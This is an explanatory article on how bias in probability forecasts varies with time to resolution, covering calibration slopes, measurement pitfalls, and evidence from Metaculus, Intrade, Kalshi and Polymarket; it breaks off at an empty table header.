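# How forecast bias changes as the outcome approaches, and whether early checks keep self-reported figures honest

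## What bias at a given distance from the outcome means and how it is measured

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that an event will happen. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain, traders produce them as prices on prediction markets, and companies make them when they estimate how often their own products will fail. Any single forecast can miss through bad luck, but a forecaster is biased if, over many forecasts, events happen systematically more or less often than the forecaster predicted.

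The bias can depend on how far off the outcome is. A forecaster might give the sitting president a 55% chance of winning re-election a year before the 3 November vote, 70% a month before and 90% the day before. *Resolution* is the moment when the outcome is settled and observable. The *time to resolution*, or *horizon*, is the time between a forecast and its resolution. The three forecasts here have horizons of a year, a month and a day.

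If the president loses, that refutes none of the three forecasts, since even a 90% chance of winning leaves a 10% chance of defeat. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. The definition goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid, quoted in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025). To study bias by horizon, a researcher groups many forecasts by whether they were made a year, a month or a day ahead, then compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies in each group.

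### Accuracy, spread and lean

Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happened, and it should improve as resolution approaches, because polls, test results and news arrive. Two kinds of bias can also change over this period, but they do not necessarily shrink as accuracy improves. The first is in the spread of the forecasts, which can be *compressed*, or underconfident, when they are too close to 50%, or *overconfident* when they are too close to 0% or 100%. In betting and prediction markets, economists call compression the favourite-longshot bias, because favourites are priced too low and outsiders too high. The second, *directional bias*, is an average lean to one side, for example towards the outcome the forecaster wants.

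The usual measure of accuracy comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the difference between forecast and outcome. In its modern form the Brier score is

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scale ran from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice the modern ones.)

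Accuracy can improve while bias gets worse. In a made-up example, a forecaster knows nothing useful about 200 questions a year before they resolve and gives each event a 50% chance. Half of the events happen, so the calibration is perfect and the Brier score is 0.25. By the day before resolution, the forecaster has learned a lot and says 95% on 100 of the questions and 5% on the other 100. 85 events happen in the first group and 15 in the second. The Brier score has fallen to 0.1375, a large gain in accuracy, but the forecaster is now overconfident, with forecasts ten percentage points too extreme at both ends.

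Statisticians can split the Brier score into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to uncertainty that the forecaster could not remove. In the example, miscalibration accounts for 0.01 of the 0.1375 (the ten-point gap, squared) and uncertainty for the remaining 0.1275. In real data, the miscalibration part is often tiny. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, did the split for Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and earn reputation points. Miscalibration contributed 0.0023 to the Brier score on questions with a fixed resolution date and about 0.011 on questions whose event could happen at any time before a deadline. That is nearly five times as much, yet the difference would hardly show in the total score, so a Brier score alone is a poor way to find bias.

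A well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to be chosen. Another forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest about 0.5%, and one of the five becomes pope. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but much more useful.

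Hoga and Lehmann compare the forecaster to an archer. Standing further from the target scatters the arrows more widely but should not move their average landing point away from the centre. On that view, a hard question makes forecasts less precise but does not affect their calibration. Hoga and Lehmann assume this, with some support from their own data, in which reweighting the questions by topic barely changed the result. It is doubtful as a general rule about forecast horizon, because market prices are compressed a month or more before settlement but, on average, are not compressed in the same way in the last hour.

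Brier's original paper shows directional bias in a set of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when they put it at 40% to 59%, it rained 29% of the time. The observed frequency fell within the stated range only in the lowest class, under 20%. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they overestimated the chance of rain nearly everywhere on the scale.

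### The calibration slope

To put numbers on spread and lean, researchers fit a line between what forecasters stated and what happened:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b · logit(p)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below, and it stretches the ends of the scale, where going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds. P(y = 1) is how often events happen when the forecast is p. The factor b is the *calibration slope*. When a = 0 and b = 1, the stated probabilities are right. A slope above 1 means the forecasts were compressed and should have been more extreme, while a slope below 1 means they were overconfident.

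A stated probability of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and a logit of 0.847. With a = 0 and b = 1.32, the corrected logit is 1.118, the odds are 3.06, and the probability is about 75%. With b = 0.8 instead, the corrected logit is 0.678, the odds are 1.97, and the probability is about 66%. The first value of b comes from *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), which found an average slope of 1.32 on the American exchange Kalshi for trades more than a month before settlement, and 0.99 for trades in the last hour.

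The intercept a measures a consistent tendency for forecasts to be too high or too low. A negative a lowers every forecast, which corrects for habitual overstatement. The table gives the observed frequencies for five stated probabilities under three kinds of bias.

| Stated | Compressed (a = 0, b = 1.32) | Overconfident (a = 0, b = 0.8) | Leaning high (a = −0.3, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 85% | 87% |
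| 70% | 75% | 66% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 30% | 25% | 34% | 24% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 8% |

Doctors use the same pair of measures. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of risk models for surgical patients, separates the average miss from the slope. Its example of a slope below 1 is a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group of patients whose true risk is 75%.

Spread and lean are easy to confuse when most questions concern unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster says 20% on every question and the correct slope is 1.32 with a = 0. The events then happen about 14% of the time, so the average forecast is six points too high. The error arises because the forecaster stays too close to 50%, but it looks like a lean towards "yes" because every forecast is below 50%. Reversing each question ("will it *not* happen?") helps to tell the two apart, since the slope stays the same and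 the intercept changes sign. A directional finding therefore means little unless the researcher reports which way the questions were worded and which outcome the forecaster had a stake in.

### Four ways to find a horizon effect that is not there

All of this assumes that the forecasts are grouped correctly. Researchers can easily get this wrong, most commonly by sorting forecasts by the date each question actually ended.

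Suppose that in January a forecaster gives 50% to each of 100 questions of the form "will it happen by 31 December?", and that 50% is exactly right. Fifty of the events happen: four in each month from January to November, and six in December. A question closes as "yes" as soon as its event happens, but it can close as "no" only at the deadline. If a researcher groups the questions by when they closed, the four that closed within a month are all "yes", so the forecast was 50% and the observed frequency is 100%. The same is true for each later month through November. The remaining 56 questions closed in December, six as "yes" and 50 as "no", so the observed frequency there is 11%. The forecasts now look far too low at short horizons and far too high at the longest, although all of them were correct. Grouping the questions by their *scheduled* closing date, which the forecaster knew when making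 the forecast, avoids this problem. All 100 questions then fall into one group, a year ahead, and 50 of the 100 events happened, as forecast.

It is easy to make the same mistake without noticing by downloading a dataset before all the deadlines have passed, because the dataset includes questions that resolved "yes" early but leaves out those still open. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. In samples taken before the last scheduled date, the forecasts looked too low. On Metaculus, Lehmann found 2,018 yes-or-no questions with a verified outcome in August 2024, of which only 35 had a scheduled date in the future. Those 35 questions, 1.7% of the sample, raised the observed frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

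The effect can outweigh everything else when a larger share of questions is still open. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions that asked for the date of an AI development. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. The author points out that questions about developments that arrived early were the most likely to have resolved by then, so the six early resolutions may or may not mean that AI was progressing faster than forecasters expected.

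Paleka and colleagues describe a further consequence for tests in which a language model "forecasts" events that have already taken place. In 2025 a tester might pick the 2021 question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because "yes" could not have come before 2026. They found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another could be deduced this way. Their rule, which also removes Lehmann's bias, is to keep only questions for which the tester could by now verify every possible answer.

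Hoga and Lehmann checked 2,005 Metaculus questions by hand and found that about half were exposed to this problem. Of these, 798 could end early only with a "yes" and 197 only with a "no", where the false pattern runs the other way. Market data can have the same problem. Le counts time backwards from each contract's close, so wherever an exchange closes a contract as soon as the event happens, "yes" outcomes are concentrated at short horizons.

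Trades made after the outcome is known can also distort the measurements. If polls close on 3 November and broadcasters call the race that night, the exchange may not pay out until a day or more later, and trading continues in the meantime. A researcher who uses the price one day before settlement may record 97 cents, when traders already know the winner, although the price on the eve of the vote was 70 cents. For that contract, the Brier score drops from 0.09 to 0.0009, which makes the traders' forecasts look much more accurate than they were. The measured bias changes too, because contracts at 97 cents that always pay out count as slightly underpriced. Counting back from the event instead of the settlement avoids this, though for a court ruling or a policy announcement it can be hard to say when the outcome became known. Le excludes trades below 5 cents and above 95, which should remove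 many of these prices but will miss some.

Questions also tend to differ between horizons. For example, people usually forecast football matches days ahead and the climate years ahead. If the distant questions mostly concern rare events, long-range forecasts will have better (lower) Brier scores without any skill. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 for even chances and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. niplav encountered the problem of differing questions in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, which uses data from two forecasting websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. Across all forecasts, accuracy was higher at short range on Metaculus but not on PredictionBook. When niplav followed the same question through time, accuracy rose towards the end on both sites.

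A changing mix of contracts can also distort the slope. In Le's figures for political contracts on Kalshi, the slope is 1.32 three to six hours before the close, 0.93 one to three hours before, and 1.34 in the last hour. Le attributes the dip to the mix of contracts traded in the one-to-three-hour window rather than to a change in traders' caution. Contracts about the Trump administration, with a moderate slope of 1.08, made up 63% of the trades in that window, while the strongly compressed Electoral College contracts (slope 1.81) made up only 7.4%, and a few thin markets had slopes far below 1.

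Distinguishing a true frequency of 75% from a stated probability of 70% takes roughly 300 independent questions, by the usual standard of two standard errors. Lehmann's Metaculus sample has 435,259 forecasts but only 2,018 events, or some 216 forecasts per event. Forecasts on the same event are not independent, because they are all scored against the same outcome. Likewise, ten thousand traders who paid 70 cents for the winner of one election provide only one observation about elections.

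Le's paper shows how ignoring this makes an estimate look too precise. For political contracts on Kalshi, Le estimated that large trades have a slope 0.53 higher than trades of a single contract, and measured the uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times. Redrawing individual trades gave a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.75. Redrawing whole markets, which kept all trades on one question together, gave 0.13 to 1.29. Both intervals are above zero, but the second is two and a half times as wide. Even that may be too narrow, since one national swing can settle dozens of contracts on the same night. Hoga and Lehmann dealt with repeated forecasts by rerunning their analysis with only one forecast per person per event, and the result held.

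### Honest error and deliberate distortion

A calibration slope is calculated from the forecasts people stated, which may differ from what they believed. For example, a builder tells a client that there is a 90% chance of finishing by June but privately thinks the chance is 60%, and builders in that position finish on time in 50% of cases. The stated figure is 40 percentage points too high. Of these, 10 are *error*, the gap between the builder's belief and the actual rate, and 30 are *distortion*, the gap between the builder's belief and statement. The client sees only statements and outcomes, so they can measure the total but cannot directly divide it into error and distortion. The two parts can also cancel, so a builder who believed 60% but cautiously said 50% would look perfectly calibrated.

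Scoring can lead forecasters to misstate their beliefs even when they don't want to deceive anyone about the event. Brier complained of forecasters "playing the system", stating whatever would score well instead of what they thought, and he designed his score to remove that temptation. Hoga and Lehmann argue that it returns when the date of resolution is open. Metaculus awards points soon after an event happens, or after the deadline if it does not, so a forecaster who prefers points now to points next year gains by overstating the chance that the event will happen. Among events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled ones happened, compared with 17.1% of those that could happen at any time before a deadline. The difference persisted when Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts by the same person and balanced the topics.

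The overstatement is well supported, but the motive for it is less well supported. It could be distortion, or people could honestly overestimate how soon things happen. Hoga and Lehmann concede that calibration data alone cannot separate the two. They lean towards distortion because forecasts were too low in a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, and they think it implausible that a mental bias would flip with the wording. Those low forecasts rule out a simple fondness for answering "yes", but not a sincere belief that change comes quickly, which would flip in the same way.

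The distinction between error and distortion matters to anyone who hopes to improve forecasts by checking them early. Suppose the client can inspect the site in March. If the builder's problem is error, the inspection can show that the walls are behind schedule. The builder's belief then drops from 60% to 50%, and the next estimate is better. Nothing improves before March, however, and one visit may teach little. If the problem is distortion, the information alone doesn't help, because the builder can learn that the chance is 50% and still say 90%. The prospect of the visit can help, even on the day the builder first gives a figure, provided that the builder loses something if the walls are not there. It may also affect only the part that the client will inspect, so that the builder gives a realistic date for the walls and keeps an optimistic one for the roof.

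The date of the check matters too. On Metaculus, forecasters get the early reward only if the event happens, and Hoga and Lehmann say this asymmetry tempts people to overstate the event's probability. For most purposes, they favour scoring the forecast on a date fixed in advance, whatever has happened by then.

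## Prediction-market prices from months to minutes before settlement

Prediction-market contracts pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys a contract for 70 cents and holds it until settlement makes money on average only if the event is more than 70% likely, so newspapers and researchers read the price as a 70% probability. How accurate this is depends on how long the contract has left. Economists have a theory of why prices long before settlement should be compressed towards 50 cents, and data from months ahead mostly agree with it. In the last days and hours, the pattern differs by subject, and some of it may come from how researchers count time.

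### Money that earns nothing while it waits

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, based their theory on a cost that earlier models had left out. A trader who buys a contract cannot use the money until the event resolves, and in the model it earns nothing in the meantime.

Each trader in the model has a fixed budget, doesn't mind risk, and holds a belief q about the chance of the event. A dollar received at resolution is worth only 1/b dollars today, where b is a number above 1 that grows with the wait. For someone who wants a 10% yearly return and has a year to wait, b is 1.1. A contract at price p costs p now and is worth q/b on average, so a trader buys only if

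q > pb.

A trader who finds the price too high can take the other side. That costs 1 − p and pays a dollar if the event does not happen, so it is worthwhile only if

1 − q > (1 − p)b.

Anyone whose belief lies between the two thresholds stays out of the market.

At a price of 80 cents, with b = 1.1, people buy only if they believe the probability is above 88% and sell only if they believe it is below 78%. The range in which they stay out extends eight points above the price but only two below, because a buyer ties up 80 cents per contract and a seller only 20. At a price of 20 cents the range runs from 12% to 22%, and at 50 cents it is symmetrical, from 45% to 55%. The range is always b − 1 wide, which is ten points here.

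When the price is above 50 cents, a longer wait usually drives away more buyers than sellers, so the price falls until the two sides balance. Below 50 cents, the reverse happens and the price rises. Page and Clemen prove this for small costs of waiting if beliefs are more crowded on the side of the price away from 50% than on the side toward it. Many ordinary single-peaked distributions meet this condition.

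Prices would be somewhat compressed even if nobody minded waiting, a result that Page and Clemen take from earlier work on racetrack betting. At a price of 80 cents, $100 buys 125 "yes" contracts or 500 "no" contracts. Every contract has a trader on each side, so the market balances only if four in five traders buy "yes". Those four in five must believe that the chance is above 80%, which puts the median belief above the price.

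A made-up market shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that beliefs run from 60% to 100%, with most traders near 80% and steadily fewer towards either end. Solving the model's equation for the balancing price gives:

| Cost of waiting | Price | Share of traders who trade |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = 1) | 74.3 cents | 100% |
| b = 1.1 | 73.8 cents | 60% |
| b = 1.2 | 73.0 cents | 26% |

Disagreement and fixed budgets push the price nearly six cents below the median belief here. Waiting for settlement lowers it by only about one cent more, and its main effect is that few people trade. Other distributions of belief give larger shifts. In Page and Clemen's own simulations, with 10,000 artificial traders per market, waiting distorted prices most near 0 and 1.

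The model includes only the purchase and the resolution, whereas real traders can sell at any time and get their money back early. It also rules out some trades that happen in practice. If savings accounts pay 5% a year, no profit-seeker should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract with a year to run, yet Page and Clemen observed such purchases. They suggest that some of these buyers enjoy gambling or want to influence the price others see.

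### The test on Intrade

The data came from Intrade, an online exchange, and covered markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007. After dropping markets with hardly any trading, Page and Clemen had 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets. They grouped the markets into 597 "competitions", such as all the contracts on one Senate seat, and drew ten trades from each so that a presidential race with tens of thousands of trades would not outweigh an Oscar category with a few dozen.

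Contracts at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. For political contracts, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were compressed toward 50 cents more strongly in trades made over 100 days before expiry than in later ones, in both political and non-political markets, although the estimates beyond 100 days are noisy. The fitted curve implies a calibration slope that rises from about 1.14 at expiry to roughly 1.5 at 200 days before expiry. These slopes are approximate because the published effect of time is given to only one digit.

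A simple rule taken from the older half of the markets, to buy above 50 cents and sell below, earned 9.55% on average when applied to the newer half. A trader who discounts the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing from it. This fits the theory that a bias can survive only if correcting it isn't worth the wait. But 25% is a high rate, so most people with a savings account would have found the trade attractive.

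Distant prices on Intrade were compressed even though it already paid interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen offer two reasons. People who like betting lose the chance to bet again while their money is tied up, and skilled traders can earn more by using the money for other trades. Someone who makes 2% per trade, for example, earns more than 10% in five trades. Page and Clemen show that time preference alone could produce the pattern, but they don't show that it is the actual cause. Another possible explanation is that less information is available a year ahead.

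### Kalshi and Polymarket, subject by subject

Le had far more data, 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, from Kalshi, which a US federal agency regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. The rise in Kalshi's average slope, from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month, combines subjects that behave differently. These are the Kalshi slopes by time to the contract's close:

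| Time to close | Politics | Sports | Crypto | Finance | Weather | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.96 |
| 1 week–1 month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 2–7 days | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 24–48 h | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 12–24 h | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 6–12 h | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
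| 3–6 h | 1.32 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1–3 h | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Under 1 h | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Political prices are compressed (too close to 50 cents) at every horizon but one, and that exception is due to an unusual mix of contracts. If the intercept is near zero, a 70-cent political contract a week before its close corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices are too extreme throughout the last two days, with a slope below 1, and 70 cents in the last hour corresponds to about 64%. Sports prices are close to accurate in the last week but heavily compressed more than a month out. When Le repeated the comparison without assuming any particular curve, contracts at 75 cents paid out 88.6% of the time in politics and 69.1% in weather across all horizons.

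The evidence that slopes rise with horizon is weaker than the evidence that they differ between subjects. Polymarket has enough data for only three of the six subjects. Its sports slope is 0.92 three to six hours before the close and 1.34 more than a month before. Over the same range, the crypto slope rises only from 0.97 to 1.07, and the political slope falls from 1.51 to 1.08, after peaking at 2.08 between two days and a week. Le describes the long-horizon pattern as visible on Polymarket too, but this is hardly true outside sports. Political compression appears on both exchanges, with an average slope of 1.61 on Kalshi and 1.45 on Polymarket, excluding the last three hours, where Polymarket's timestamps are too imprecise.

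Hourly crypto contracts and same-day sports bets exist only close to their end, so the rows of the table compare different sets of contracts. Le therefore selected 2,859 Kalshi contracts that people traded in all four periods: the last day, the rest of the last week, the rest of the last month, and before that. From nearest to furthest, the political slopes for these contracts were 1.34, 1.24, 1.34 and 1.63, and the sports slopes rose from 0.89 to 1.37. The crypto and weather slopes became erratic because few of those contracts last that long. The greater compression beyond a month therefore isn't just a change in what people were trading for politics and sports, though it might be for crypto and weather.

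The individual cells are also noisy. When Le accounted for all trades on one event sharing an outcome, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and estimation noise made up roughly half of the variation between slopes. A gap as large as the one between politics and weather is too big for this noise to explain, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between neighbouring rows mean little.

### Weather contracts in the last twelve hours

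A second study of weather markets, this one on Polymarket, also finds that prices become too extreme towards the end. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, examined 2,189 daily markets on the highest temperature in ten cities. Each market offers seven to eleven temperature ranges, exactly one of which wins. They measured time back from the day's temperature peak rather than from settlement, which should exclude most trades made after the answer was known.

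Six hours before the peak, favourites (contracts at 75 to 95 cents) were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. A contract at 85 cents won about three times in four. Contracts under 10 cents were overpriced by less than one point two days ahead, and became slightly too cheap between nine and three hours before the peak. The two late errors are linked because, if the favourite's price is ten points too high, the remaining ranges must win more often than their prices imply, with the difference spread over six or more of them.

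Meanwhile the forecasts as a whole improved as the peak approached, and the Brier score, computed over all the ranges in a market, was lowest one hour before it. Few contracts trade at 75 to 95 cents, so a large error there barely affects the total score, and correcting the prices can improve it only a little. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction to the markets up to May and applied it to the July markets, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

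In a simulation, 184 bets of $10 each against the favourites in July returned 51% after fees, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 103%, and the calculation ignores the gap between buying and selling prices. The direction of the error is convincing, particularly since Le found the same on Kalshi, but its size in a new season is uncertain.

### The last ten minutes of a game

Sports contracts seem to err the other way at the end. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analysed 23 million Kalshi trades made between March and May 2026 on the winners of games in the main North American basketball, baseball and ice hockey leagues. From four hours to half an hour before the end, prices matched outcomes almost perfectly. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope was 1.62 in basketball, 2.05 in baseball and about 4.6 in ice hockey. Hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40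 cents hardly ever paid out, and those priced well above 50 cents nearly always did.

Readers who compare these papers need to watch the parameters, because a number above 1 doesn't always mean the same thing.

| Study | Parameter | What the curve does | Prices are compressed if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and Clemen | γ | turns true frequencies into prices | below 1 |
| Le | b | turns prices into true frequencies | above 1 |
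| Moshrefi | γ, a and α | turns prices into true frequencies | above 1 |

Page and Clemen's overall γ of 0.80 is therefore equivalent to a slope of 1/0.80, or 1.25, in Le's terms. Le calls the slope b, and Moshrefi calls it a.

Moshrefi's discussion seems to contain the same confusion. One sentence describes prices as "pulled away from 1/2 toward 0 or 1", but the measured curve shows the reverse. If contracts at 40 cents almost never win, the price is too close to 1/2, and the outcomes lie near 0 and 1. Moshrefi also contrasts the traders with people in lottery experiments, who typically act as if small chances were larger than they are, and whose α is below 1. But in those experiments α describes a curve from true probabilities to the weight people give them. Moshrefi's curve runs from prices to true frequencies, and swapping the two axes turns α into 1/α. Once both curves run the same way,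 the late trades resemble the lottery results, with outsiders overpriced.

That matters for hedging, the explanation Moshrefi prefers. The argument is that people who have bet on the losing team buy the leading team's contract late in the game to limit their losses, and pay more than it is worth. If enough of them did so, that contract would be too expensive, but in the data it is too cheap.

Trades on games that are practically decided might account for the step, but not simply by adding near-certain winners to the data. Once a team leads by 20 points with a minute to play, its contract trades at 98 or 99 cents and always pays out. Many such trades would make favourites near the top of the scale look slightly underpriced, but they wouldn't affect contracts at 40 cents.

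A version of this explanation based on leftover offers works better. A hockey game in overtime ends with the first goal, and until then both teams' contracts may trade near 50 cents. If trading continues for even a few seconds after the goal, fast traders can sell the losing team's contracts to anyone whose offer to buy at 40, 30 or 20 cents is still standing. In the record, contracts traded at 20 to 40 cents would then never win, and the win rate would jump at 50 cents.

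Moshrefi measures time back from the actual end of the game, which could produce the pattern even without late trades, because a comeback delays the end. Suppose that in 100 hockey games a team trails by one goal with five minutes left, and its contract trades at 18 cents. In 64 games it fails to score again and loses within ten minutes. In the other 36 it equalises, goes to overtime, and wins 18, so the price was exactly right. But the 64 defeats fall in the "last ten minutes" group, where the team never wins, while the overtime games end later and so fall in an earlier group, where it wins half the time. Sorting forecasts by the date a question actually ended creates the same error over longer periods.

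Both of these mechanisms would be strongest in ice hockey, where a trailing team must nearly always draw level before it can win, and weaker in basketball, where a single basket can turn a loss into a win. Moshrefi found the same order. However, if comebacks had merely moved to an earlier group, outsiders should win more often than their prices imply between 10 and 30 minutes before the end, but Moshrefi reports mild compression there as well. Grouping trades by the time left on the game clock, and dropping those made after the deciding play, would settle the question. Until someone does this, the step is weak evidence that traders misjudge the closing minutes. Le's slope of 1.10 for sports in the last hour is probably a better guide to how far off the prices are.

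### Counting contracts, dollars or events

How researchers weight the trades can matter as much as how they count time. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated what buyers on Polymarket would have earned by holding their contracts to the end, using 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Compression implies that cheap contracts lose money and expensive ones make some. Whether the cheap ones, under 10 cents, lost money depended on the unit:

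| Each of these counts equally | Return on contracts under 10 cents | Return on contracts at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Dollar spent | −19.35% (95% interval includes zero) | +0.83% |
| Event, with all its contracts | +4.09% | positive |

An average return can change sign depending on whether it is calculated per contract or per event. In an invented example, someone puts a dollar on each of 50 contracts priced at 5 cents. Forty are on outsiders in one crowded election, and all lose. The other ten belong to ten separate events, and one of them wins, for a gain of 1,900%. The average return is −60% per contract but +82% per event. Both figures are correct, but the second counts the election and its 40 losers only once.

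On Polymarket, bets on outsiders tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most money. In crypto and politics, bets on outsiders lost money and bets on favourites made money, whether each contract or each dollar counted equally. In sports, bets on outsiders made money under both methods.

These returns pool all horizons, but the same choice of how to weight trades affects any slope by horizon. The slopes in Le's table are weighted by contract, so one trade of 10,000 contracts counts as much as 10,000 trades of one contract. Trades of more than 10,000 contracts make up 0.15% of trades on Kalshi and about 15% of the volume. When Le counted each trade once, the political slopes fell by 0.33 on average, which makes political prices look much less compressed, though still compressed.

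### Disagreement, and reactions to news

Interest lost on locked-up money cannot explain the compression of political prices in the last week before settlement. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting a week costs about a tenth of a percent, so the range of beliefs in which traders stay out is about a tenth of a percentage point wide. Even at 25% a year, the range is less than half a point wide, whereas by Le's figures a 70-cent political contract is priced about 13 points too low a week before settlement.

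Disagreement among traders can compress prices however long remains before settlement. In the model above, widely different beliefs compress the price even when b = 1, and Le suggests that political markets attract people with strong, opposed convictions. Trading fees are a less likely explanation, since on Kalshi they average 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract and hardly vary by subject. Politics was also the most compressed category on Intrade, some twenty years earlier and with different traders, which supports the disagreement explanation. But none of these studies measured traders' beliefs. The samples also contain few independent elections, and if most favourites win on a single night, the results look just like compression. On Kalshi, the effect was strongest in contracts on the US Electoral College.

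But disagreement cannot make prices too extreme, so it doesn't explain the weather prices. Le suggests that traders overreact to forecasts. Suppose a new forecast justifies moving the price from 50% to 70%. If traders move it to 80%, the price is too far from 50% and the slope falls below 1. If they move it only to 60%, the price is too close to 50% and the slope rises above 1. The economists Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler hypothesize that people make both errors, reading too much into weak signals and too little into strong ones.

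Applied to horizon, the hypothesis would suggest that prices are overconfident early on, when most news is weak, and compressed near the end, when news is decisive. The last minutes of hockey games would fit this pattern if the step there is real, but most of the other evidence does not. Prices months ahead are compressed on Intrade and, in most subjects, on Kalshi, and weather prices become overconfident just when the information is best. The hypothesis might still hold if a good forecast is a weak signal about the question being traded. For example, a forecaster can be fairly sure of a warm afternoon but quite unsure which side of a range boundary the maximum temperature will fall on. Testing this would require a record of the forecasts traders had seen at each moment, alongside the prices. Qiu and Qiu plan to compare market prices with public forecasts, which would be a first step.

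### Would paying interest help?

Over months and years, the cost of waiting is large enough to matter, and exchanges have begun to compensate for it. Kalshi started paying interest on open positions in October 2024. Polymarket followed in September 2025, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. Few long contracts have resolved since, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) used a simulation. The traders were large language models, half instructed to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. The markets resolved in either four days or two years, with or without interest, and the models received the same information in every case. Maresca knew the true probability of each event and could compare it directly with the price.

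As in the made-up market earlier, a longer wait reduced participation much more than it changed the price. Moving resolution from four days away to two years away added only 0.72 percentage points to the pricing error, while the share of wealth traders put into the market fell from 74.9% to 16.9%. When traders earned interest, that share recovered to 61.6%, and about 83% of the added error disappeared.

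Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, citing biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points from Page and Clemen. The comparison is weak, partly because the 10.9 is the percentage of 20-cent political contracts that paid out, which makes the gap 9.1 points. More importantly, the Intrade gaps reflect every source of bias, including disagreement, whereas Maresca's 0.72 points reflect only the wait until settlement, so both results could be right.

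Language models are also an odd substitute for the human traders Page and Clemen had in mind. Maresca cites research in which markets of language models had smaller bubbles than human markets and followed textbook theory more closely. Page and Clemen gave traders' wish to bet again soon as one reason Intrade's interest payments failed, but that reason doesn't apply to a model told to maximise its wealth. The exchanges' interest is also less generous than it sounds, because they pay it on a position's current value. A trader who spends $500 on contracts that then halve in price earns interest on only $250, and may still lose the whole stake.

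Evidence from Polymarket also suggests that the cost of capital is not the main reason outsiders are overpriced. In some events there, traders can use the same collateral for several mutually exclusive outcomes, which reduces the cash they need to sell an overpriced outsider. If locked-up money were the main obstacle, outsiders in those events should be less overpriced, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers' losses on them were no smaller. That test pools contracts of all lengths, and the cost of a short wait is trivial anyway, so it is weak evidence about contracts with years to run. The first two-year contracts to have earned interest on Kalshi from the start are only reaching settlement in autumn 2026.

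## Forecasting platforms, professional surveys and long-range panels

Volunteers who post forecasts on websites and economists who answer surveys have no money tied up until the outcome is known. If market prices for distant events are compressed because capital is locked up, these groups' long-range forecasts should not be compressed in the same way. Their forecasts should be compressed too if the cause is instead that people know less about distant events and retreat towards 50%.

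Neither prediction fully matches the records. Individual volunteers overestimate the chance of distant events, even those they already consider likely, and economists are too sure of their forecasts for the following year.

### PredictionBook and Metaculus

PredictionBook is older than Metaculus and has more resolved long-range forecasts. A 2021 extract contains 47,548 predictions by 1,846 people on 14,033 questions. The last two columns of the table come from a straight-line correction fitted to half of the data from people with at least 25 forecasts.

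| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | A stated 70% meant about | A stated 20% meant about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
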